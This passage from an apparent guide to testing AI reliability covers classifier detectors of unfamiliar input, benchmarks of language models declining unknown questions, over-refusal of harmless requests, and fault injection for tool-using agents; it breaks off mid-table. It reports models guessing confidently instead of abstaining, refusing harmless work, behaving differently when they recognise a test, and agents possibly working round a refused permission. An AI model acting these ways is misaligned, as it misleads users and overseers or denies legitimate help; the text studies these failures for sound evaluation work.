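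The test set can be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class the model had been trained on. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and rose to 0.911 after the researchers fixed the error.

### Selective prediction

A false alarm can still be useful, because the classifier may have been about to get that familiar input wrong. In selective prediction, the research name for abstaining below a threshold, testers account for this by measuring the error rate among only the answers the system gives.

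Suppose a classifier gets 45 of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. (It can get the other 40 right if, for example, a new camera has changed how the pictures look but not the correct answers.) Its error rate is 105 / 1,000, or 10.5%. A detector then turns away 80 of the unfamiliar inputs, including 48 errors, and 45 of the familiar ones, including 15 errors. The classifier now answers 875 of the 1,000 inputs, a coverage of 87.5%, and makes 105 − 48 − 15 = 42 errors, so its error rate falls to 4.8%. Turning away 125 inputs at random would have left the error rate at about 10.5%.

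| Inputs turned away | Coverage | Errors among answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 105 of 1,000 | 10.5% |
| 80 unfamiliar and 45 familiar | 87.5% | 42 of 875 | 4.8% |
| All 100 unfamiliar, no familiar | 90% | 45 of 900 | 5.0% |
| Exactly the 105 errors | 89.5% | 0 of 895 | 0% |

Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and error rate, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds produces the risk-coverage curve. With a good score, the error rate drops quickly as coverage falls. An organisation can read the error rate off the curve at the coverage its fallback can support. If human readers can take 125 of every 1,000 inputs, that coverage is 87.5%.

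Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Shin and Kim note that a more accurate classifier gets a smaller area even if its score is no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They therefore subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give the same classifier. They also report a version that divides the accepted errors by all inputs, which in the example is 42 / 1,000, or 4.2%. Rejecting inputs that the classifier gets right doesn't change that figure.

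Definitions of coverage also differ. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) calculate coverage over familiar inputs only and count every answer to an unfamiliar input as an error. By their definitions, the detector in the example has a coverage of 95% and an error rate of 5.7%.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

In the table, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs leaves 45 errors, three more than the imperfect one, because it never rejects a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how often this happens with real data. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, covering new classes, changed conditions (such as blur) and deliberate attacks. Using two network designs gave 54 scenarios. They simulated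 a perfect detector by using the true labels of which images were familiar.

Even for new classes, where every answer is wrong by definition, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios. It missed a larger share under changed conditions and attacks. It also discarded many correct answers. One network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers noticeably brightened them. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped.

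Those networks are old and small by today's standards, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the problem does not depend on them. It gets worse as unfamiliar inputs get rarer. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the eye system is wrong on 5% of familiar photographs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. In a year it makes 4,900 errors on familiar photographs and 1,200 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would miss 80% of its errors. The clinic might still want that detector if the unfamiliar cases include tumours, because errors on tumours do far more harm.

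Guérin and colleagues propose judging a detector by whether it catches the classifier's wrong answers, whatever the source of the input. When they compared six detectors, the ranking for spotting unfamiliar images differed from the ranking for spotting errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies the same idea to aircraft that land by camera.

The researchers also found an easy way to improve a detector. Developers usually fit a detector to all the training images, including those the classifier gets wrong. When the researchers removed the misclassified images, one detector caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

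### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable from familiar examples alone if all combinations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are possible. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error rate approaches the best achievable rate as its training data grows, for every combination under consideration.

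The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, a blurred photograph could come from either a working camera or a faulty one. The right decision depends on how often each kind of camera produces such a picture. But the training photographs all come from working cameras, so they contain no information about faulty ones, however many are collected.

Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar input can remain unlearnable for detectors from a family of limited complexity, such as practical neural networks, even when no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. This is because a finite set of examples doesn't show where the familiar region ends.

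Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended this negative result by dropping the limit on complexity and allowing the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. They also showed that detection can work if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

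These theorems don't show that detectors fail in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may do well because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That seems plausible for inputs far from the training data, like the photograph of a shoe. But there may be no gap for a rare tumour that resembles diabetic damage, and the gap can't be measured for a disease that nobody has photographed. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, so a vendor that claims to detect "any" unfamiliar input needs to list the conditions under which the claim holds.

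### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues object more broadly that neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, which is what a detector should estimate. Distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. The researchers argue that no small adjustment will fix this.

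Their simplest experiment trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how much of the problem comes from the features, they trained an extra classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no access to the unfamiliar ones during training, so no detector using the same features could separate images that this classifier could not. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on a hard set of new classes, and existing detectors did worse. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most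 useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

Confidence scores are an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images. Many familiar photographs show several objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them, and its uncertainty looks like a response to something unfamiliar. Many unfamiliar images also get high confidence. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

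The researchers also examined several popular remedies:

- Disagreement between models shrinks as the training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.
- Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection on most of their tests, but cost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked for new images that resembled the examples of "anything else" used in training. With cups and skyscrapers as those examples, the model recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

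One answer to the critique is to change the goal, as Guérin and colleagues had already proposed. The eye clinic needs to know whether the grade is likely to be wrong, not whether the photograph comes from a different source. For that purpose, flagging an ambiguous but familiar photograph is useful, and a confidence score measures something close to what the clinic wants. Separating flaws in detectors from flaws in tests also helps. *Decodable but Not Detectable* shows that correcting a benchmark can remove some apparent failures, although it presents this as an addition to the critique, not a rebuttal.

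Changing the goal does not help with images that are both new and confidently misclassified. The critique therefore applies strongly to claims that a detector protects against everything unforeseen, and less to using the same score to decide which answers a person should check first. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves recommend that developers decide whether a model should cope with a change, such as a new hospital's camera, or flag it. Flagging every harmless change would repeat the problem of the robot and the black ceiling.

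### Results from 2025 and 2026

Shin and Kim ran one of the largest recent comparisons, testing 20 detectors on five image classifiers. They tested each classifier under 77 changed conditions, including 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths, hard natural photographs, and drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. They compared the detectors by AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. On one widely used classifier, a vision transformer, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.854, the energy score 0.774, and the Mahalanobis distance 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

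Distance can still add information when a detector combines it with confidence. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, first removes the main directions in which the features vary, because these mostly repeat information in the confidence. It then measures how far the remainder lies from training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with the confidence. By their main measure, the combined score did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests and only very slightly worse in the other three. The average gains were small, with AUROC rising from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the classifier whose confidence was least reliable. CANARY also cannot detect an input that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

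Li, Sha and colleagues used separate thresholds for unfamiliarity and confidence. They reported F1, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and gets right. On CIFAR-100, adding the best unfamiliarity score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the test included far cases, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when it included near ones. Changing how they trained the classifier raised F1 more, to as much as 64.8 with far cases and 70.8 with near ones. All these figures are inflated because they were calculated using the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test set itself.

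*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar input on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently, and found that a version's accuracy did not reliably predict how well detection worked. Many detectors performed well only on versions trained with the standard recipe. An organisation that retrains its classifier should therefore test the detector again, even if accuracy has gone up.

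Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor to predict when YOLOv8, a model that marks where objects are in a picture, will miss a person. They labelled a training image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and learns to make the two differ on unsafe images. It rejects an image when they differ too much.

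The monitor was tested on 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people, with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people when it processed every image, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. When three conventional detectors of unfamiliar input were used instead of the monitor, YOLOv8 found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the images they accepted. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the monitor had learned from labelled failures and those three had not. With a simpler monitor that used the same labels, the figure was 69.1%.

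The advantage mostly disappeared on new kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average, and a conventional distance score reached 32.8%. For bad weather, which matters most for a car, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the figure is about 85% for new kinds of image as well, but their own results table doesn't support that. They also don't report what share of all images the monitor accepted. This matters because a monitor can raise the share of people found by rejecting crowded scenes, where a detector is likely to miss someone, but a car still has to drive through those scenes.

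### Choosing a threshold and freezing it

All these scores need a threshold before they can trigger a fallback. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing one, using 24 combinations of classifier and detector and nine kinds of difficult input. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same kind of difficulty as the final test. Adding a mixture of other kinds didn't make up for its absence. If developers don't know what difficulties to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar data alone.

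The rule for picking the threshold also matters. When the researchers maximised F1, the detector rejected every input in 116 of 864 experiments. They got more balanced results by maximising the g-mean, the square root of (share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted). For example, a threshold that catches 70% of errors and accepts 90% of correct answers has a g-mean of √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79. One that catches 90% and accepts 60% has a g-mean of √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73, so maximising the g-mean selects the first.

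But the g-mean doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers would be wrong, a missed error does 50 units of harm, and a needless referral does 1. Threshold A misses 15 errors and refers 95 correct answers, which does 845 units of harm. Threshold B misses 5 and refers 380, which does 630. B is now the better choice, provided the clinic has enough readers for 425 referrals per 1,000 photographs instead of 130.

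Adjusting the threshold after seeing the test results can make a system look better than it is. Li, Sha and colleagues tuned a pair of thresholds on one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another, which gave an F1 of 26.0. Choosing the thresholds on the test images would have raised the F1 to 31.9 and lowered the confidence threshold from 0.927 to 0.371. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this problem by setting one threshold on separate validation images and keeping it for every new kind of image.

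A tester can follow the same discipline in four steps:

1. Divide the data before anyone looks at the scores, with separate parts for fitting the detector, choosing the threshold and running the final test. Keep some whole kinds of unfamiliar input for the final test only.
2. Write down the rule for choosing the threshold, including the harm assigned to each mistake and the number of referrals that the fallback can handle.
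3. Apply the rule once, and record the threshold together with the exact versions of the classifier, the detector and the software that prepares the images.
4. Run the final test, and report coverage, missed errors and false alarms separately for each kind of input.

Developers may change the threshold if the results are disappointing, but doing so uses the test set for tuning, so they need a new test set for the next final test.

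## Testing whether language models decline when they do not know

A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large collection of text and then writes its answers piece by piece. The developers of the eye system could list the cameras and patients they had evidence for, but the developers of a general chatbot have no such list, because people ask it about everything and it often answers correctly in words that no training document contained. A question beyond the model's limits may also look ordinary. A question about a village doctor's birthday has the same form as one about Einstein's, but the training text probably gives Einstein's date thousands of times and the doctor's once or never.

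Testers therefore look for the limits with kinds of question that should make a model hold back:

| Kind of question | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | When was a little-known chemist born? | Admits that it doesn't know |
| Event after training | Who won yesterday's election? | Explains that its information stops earlier, or looks it up |
| False premise | In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Points out that he won only one |
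| Missing information | My dog's dose is 5 mg per kg, so how much should I give her? | Asks what the dog weighs |
| No known answer | What did Shakespeare eat on his tenth birthday? | Explains that nobody knows |

Models that answer when they do not know have caused damage. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 cases that did not exist.

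### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only get one right if it has memorised it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their theorem subtracts three corrections from the 20%. With 100 million training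 examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, two are 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points, leaving 18% before the third. The third depends on how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and standard training keeps it small.

Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know". A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and declined everything else would never hallucinate, so the errors are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because the usual tests discourage declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer with a made-up fact.

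Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one model declines to answer and the other guesses, getting four right. Grading that counts only correct answers gives the first model 60 points and the second 64, so developers who tune for the score will favour the model that guesses, despite its 36 wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to write a confidence threshold t into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3), and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect this many points from giving it:

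expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so declining is better.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
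| 50% | 0.50 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores less than declining, however unlikely it is to be correct. At t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the cautious model in the example keeps its 60 points and the guessing model falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

Because the instructions state the threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by answering fewer questions as it rises. A tester can check this by asking the same questions with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. More than 90% of the answers given at 0.9 should be right. If the model answers as many questions at 0.9 as at 0.5, and a fifth of its answers at 0.9 are wrong, it is not following the instruction.

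The same incentive exists in training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model only for being correct, which often makes its confidence less accurate and its wrong answers more frequent on other subjects. They had the model state a confidence with each answer, and reduced its reward by the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims 90% confidence loses 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 points on average, while one that claims 30% loses only 0.21. With this reward, the model's answers and its stated confidence both became more accurate.

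One difficulty with the scoring rule is choosing the threshold t. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the use and the user, but they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds. That is a fair compromise for a public benchmark. An organisation testing its own chatbot is better placed to set t, because it knows what the chatbot is for and can estimate how much harm an error would do.

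### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Testers can check whether a model declines when it does not know either by writing questions that nobody should answer or by asking hard questions that do have answers and penalising errors.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach and is the source of the question about the dog. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones so that a model can't do well by always declining. The questions cover all the kinds in the table above except obscure facts, plus questions of personal opinion and questions whose intent is unclear. For some datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in maths and science problems. For example, "Mia buys six pens at £2 each. How much does she pay?" would become "How much does she pay?"

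Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses, a model that declines 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to decline only about 80% of them (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12%).

Results for the 20 models varied widely between datasets. Abstention was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did barely better than one with 8 billion. The 20 models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so these scores don't show how current models perform.

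The most discussed finding is that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they were made from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such pairs and found that abstention was 24% worse on average, and worse even on maths and science, the subjects of the extra training. When they let one reasoning model work for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their working, then invented a figure for the missing information in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to decline.

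Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too heavily, which fits the argument about grading. But two pairs of models are a small sample, and lengthening the reasoning of another model, OpenAI's o1, gave mixed results. Nearly all of today's leading models reason before answering, and some now give very few wrong answers to questions about obscure facts, so reasoning doesn't have to make models worse at abstaining. Those results don't show whether the models can also detect when a question lacks necessary information, which was the weak point in 2025.

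In the study, simply adding standing instructions that described when not to answer made both kinds of model decline more of the unanswerable questions, with little increase in needless abstentions. An organisation should therefore test its chatbot with the same instructions it will have in deployment, since results without them may not carry over.

### AA-Omniscience and the scores in late 2026

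*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions with known answers in business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law and software. The instructions invite a model to say that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

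The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes three figures from these marks:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right.
- The net score counts +1 for each right answer, −1 for each wrong one and 0 for the rest, and runs from −100 to 100.

The net score is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5, so a model scores higher on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

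When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best scored 13. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 36 models.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Version 1.1, released in October, dropped the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, so progress since 2025 is probably greater than the scores suggest. Artificial Analysis also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which is good evidence that the models had not memorised the public ones.

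Fable 5.2, which has the best net score, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12/21), meaning that when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than a partial answer or none.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaves very differently. Its hallucination rate is 4.2%, which Voss describes as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If it gets exactly 45% right, it gets about 2.3% wrong (4.2% of the other 55%). Applying heavier penalties to these figures changes the order:

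| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 67 | 43 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | 43 | 38 |
| 9 points (t = 0.9) | −29 | 24 |

Fable 5.2 would suit a quiz player, but on these numbers Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice when one wrong answer outweighs nine right ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, because the test instructions didn't mention a 9-point penalty, and the model might have declined more often if they had.

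The hallucination rate is also misleading when reported without accuracy, because a model can get a very low rate by declining nearly every question. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it cannot search. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, so the rise in right answers alone would be misleading. Cards vary in which results they include. In mid-2026 Mashable asked Google why its cards for Gemini models lacked hallucination data, and a spokesperson replied that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort.

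All these figures describe what a model has memorised. A chatbot with a search tool can look facts up, so it will have different limits, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards it for guessing when the search finds nothing.

### Signals that a model does not know

Benchmarks count errors after the fact. A developer also needs a signal that can detect errors while the model is in use. Choosing that signal is harder for text than for images because a language model can word the same answer in many ways.

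The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence, which the developer gets by asking how sure it is. Stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. But the model that generates the confidence figure is the same one that may be mistaken about the subject. Damani and colleagues showed that training can improve calibration. Developers still have to test whether it holds on subjects far from that training, and Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which it generalised poorly.

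A developer can check for guessing without relying on the model's self-assessment by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts are a clear sign of guessing. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked a model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. If it had answered 2 every time, the answers would have agreed perfectly despite being wrong. Models are also likely to repeat popular misconceptions consistently, because the training text repeats them.

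A model's answers can also vary between attempts at an easy question, so one right answer is weak evidence that the model is reliable. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models answer an easy question correctly on every attempt. The best score is 92.4%. A model that answers a question correctly 99.9% of the time still has about a 10% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 100 attempts.

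Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, refines the comparison by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If ten samples give the same date in ten different wordings, such as "3 July", "July 3rd" and "on the third of July", comparing the exact words gives the highest possible entropy for ten answers, 3.3 bits. The semantic entropy is 0, because the answers form a single group. If four samples mean July, three mean June and three mean January, it is 1.6 bits. This method removes false alarms caused by wording, but it doesn't detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. On a specialised subject, the program that groups the answers may also make errors about which technical answers are equivalent.

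A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers as it works and predicts whether its answer will be right. It can detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the final answer, such as internal signs that a problem is unsolvable. However, familiarity can make these internal signals misleading too. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that, in one model it studied, an internal "I don't know" response was on by default and a familiar name switched it off. If the model recognised the name but didn't have the fact, the response could switch off by mistake, and the model made something up. A familiar name with a missing fact is a near case for a language model, like the tumour that resembles diabetic damage.

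A probe also has to learn from labelled examples, and it may do badly on subjects that those examples didn't cover. The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on labelled images lost most of its advantage on new kinds of pictures, and there is no obvious reason to expect better results with text. Most customers of commercial chatbots can't use probes because they have no access to the model's internals.

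Repeated sampling is probably the best starting point for an outside tester. If a model's answers to the same question disagree, that is good evidence that it doesn't know, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it does. The tester should set the threshold on some subjects and measure performance on others, just as she would hold back whole kinds of unfamiliar photograph.

### Declining too much

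A model can also refuse questions that it could have answered well. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions, of which 800 have answers:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 answerable questions | 680 | 40 | 80 |
| 200 unanswerable questions | none possible | 50 | 150 |

Of the 1,000 questions in the test, 200 were unanswerable. The model declined 150 of these, or 75%, which researchers call its abstention recall. It declined 230 questions in total, so its abstention precision, the share of declined questions that were unanswerable, was 65%. It also declined 80 of the 800 answerable questions, or 10%. It answered the other 770 questions, a coverage of 77%, and got 90 of them wrong, or 12%.

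Some of those 80 refusals may not have been mistakes, because the model may not have known the answers. The tester can check by asking each of the 80 questions again several times, to reduce the effect of luck, and requiring a best guess each time. If the model reliably gets 50 right, those 50 refusals were needless. The other 30 prevented wrong answers, and counting them as justified raises the precision to 180/230, or 78%.

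A single combined score can hide how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions from Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), reports an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts all of 100 questions and gets 60 right has an F1 of 0.6. So does a model that attempts 50 and gets 45 right, but the first model made 40 errors and the second made five. It is better to report right answers, wrong answers, justified refusals and needless refusals separately at each threshold tested. Even then, a model that recognises the test may decline more readily than it does with ordinary users.

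Chatbots also refuse for reasons unrelated to knowledge, because developers train them to turn down dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable refuses a biology question that Mythos answers correctly, the safeguard is probably the cause. Testers should record such refusals separately from those caused by ignorance, since giving a model more knowledge won't fix an oversensitive safeguard.

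A new model can have better safeguards than its predecessor and still refuse more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably, but it also refuses more harmless requests on cyber-related coding tests. Handling unsafe requests better doesn't have to mean refusing more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

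### When the user needs help urgently

Declining counts as a safe state only if the user can afford to go elsewhere. Suppose somebody asks whether a relative's symptoms require an ambulance. Say a wrong answer does 100 units of harm on average and a bare "I can't help with that" does 20, because the user loses time. Answering with a probability p of being right does (1 − p) × 100 units, which is less than 20 when p is above 0.8. In general:

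threshold = 1 − (harm from refusing / harm from a wrong answer)

If the refusal also gives the emergency number and tells the user to call it now, its harm might fall to 5 units, which would raise the threshold to 0.95. Improving the refusal therefore makes it reasonable for the model to decline more often. An organisation can use this threshold as t in the scoring rule, which then deducts 4 points for an error with the bare refusal and 19 with the better one.

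A model that cannot answer a question fully can usually still give part of an answer. It may be unable to give the toxic dose of an unusual drug but still be able to say with certainty that the user should phone a poison centre and keep the packaging. Kalai and colleagues recommend that a model give the most useful response in which it is sufficiently confident, and Kirichenko and colleagues count a partial answer that leaves out the uncertain part as an abstention. A test that records only "answered" or "declined" would mark such a partial answer the same as a bare refusal.

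For urgent questions, the tester has to grade what the refusal contains. OpenAI's HealthBench grades responses this way, using marking schemes that doctors wrote for 5,000 health conversations, some about emergency referrals. For a chatbot that isn't meant to give medical advice, it may be enough to check whether the response recognises the emergency, names a service that exists in the user's country, puts it in the first sentence, and avoids guessing at a dose. The tester can ask each question in calm and urgent versions and count how often the urgent version gets the right referral.

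## Testing whether agents stop, ask or undo

An agent acts through tools, such as a database search, a payment service or an email program. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, often for dozens of steps. A chatbot that invents a refund policy gives one wrong answer, but an agent can issue a refund under that policy, change the order record and email the customer before anyone reads what it wrote.

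Small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 20-step task without error 82% of the time (0.99^20) and a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. If an agent stops while moving customer records from an old database to a new one, neither database has all the records.

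### Marking what can be undone

The tester first lists every action the agent can take and marks whether it can be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for the hardest to reverse. R1 actions can be reversed exactly, and R2 actions leave a small difference that the user accepts. Sending content to outsiders is R4, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Unclassified tools are also R4.

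Exact reversal has three requirements:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A refund fails the last two, since the customer has the money and may have to agree to return it.

Labelling how hard an action is to reverse depends on judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these labels with help from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to reverse than the draft had. It seems sensible to have two people label each action and keep the more cautious label.

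In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edit. A test of undoing should therefore include a change that someone else makes after the agent acts.

### Injecting faults and scoring the response

Next, the tester injects faults, which means making a tool misbehave on purpose. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record a normal run and then replay it with one tool response changed, so that they can attribute a change in behaviour to the fault. For an agent that handles refunds, the faults might be:

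| Fault | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | The payment service times out | Checks whether the payment went through before trying again |
| Stale data | The order record is a week old | Notices the date and fetches a newer record, or warns the user |
| Contradictory instruction | One policy page allows 30 days for returns and another allows 14 | Points out the conflict and asks which applies |
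| Missing permission | The service refuses a refund above £500 | Reports the refusal and doesn't look for a way round it |
| Impossible task | The order doesn't exist | Explains this and stops |

The tester then records five things about each run:

| Does the agent... | Measure |
|---|---|
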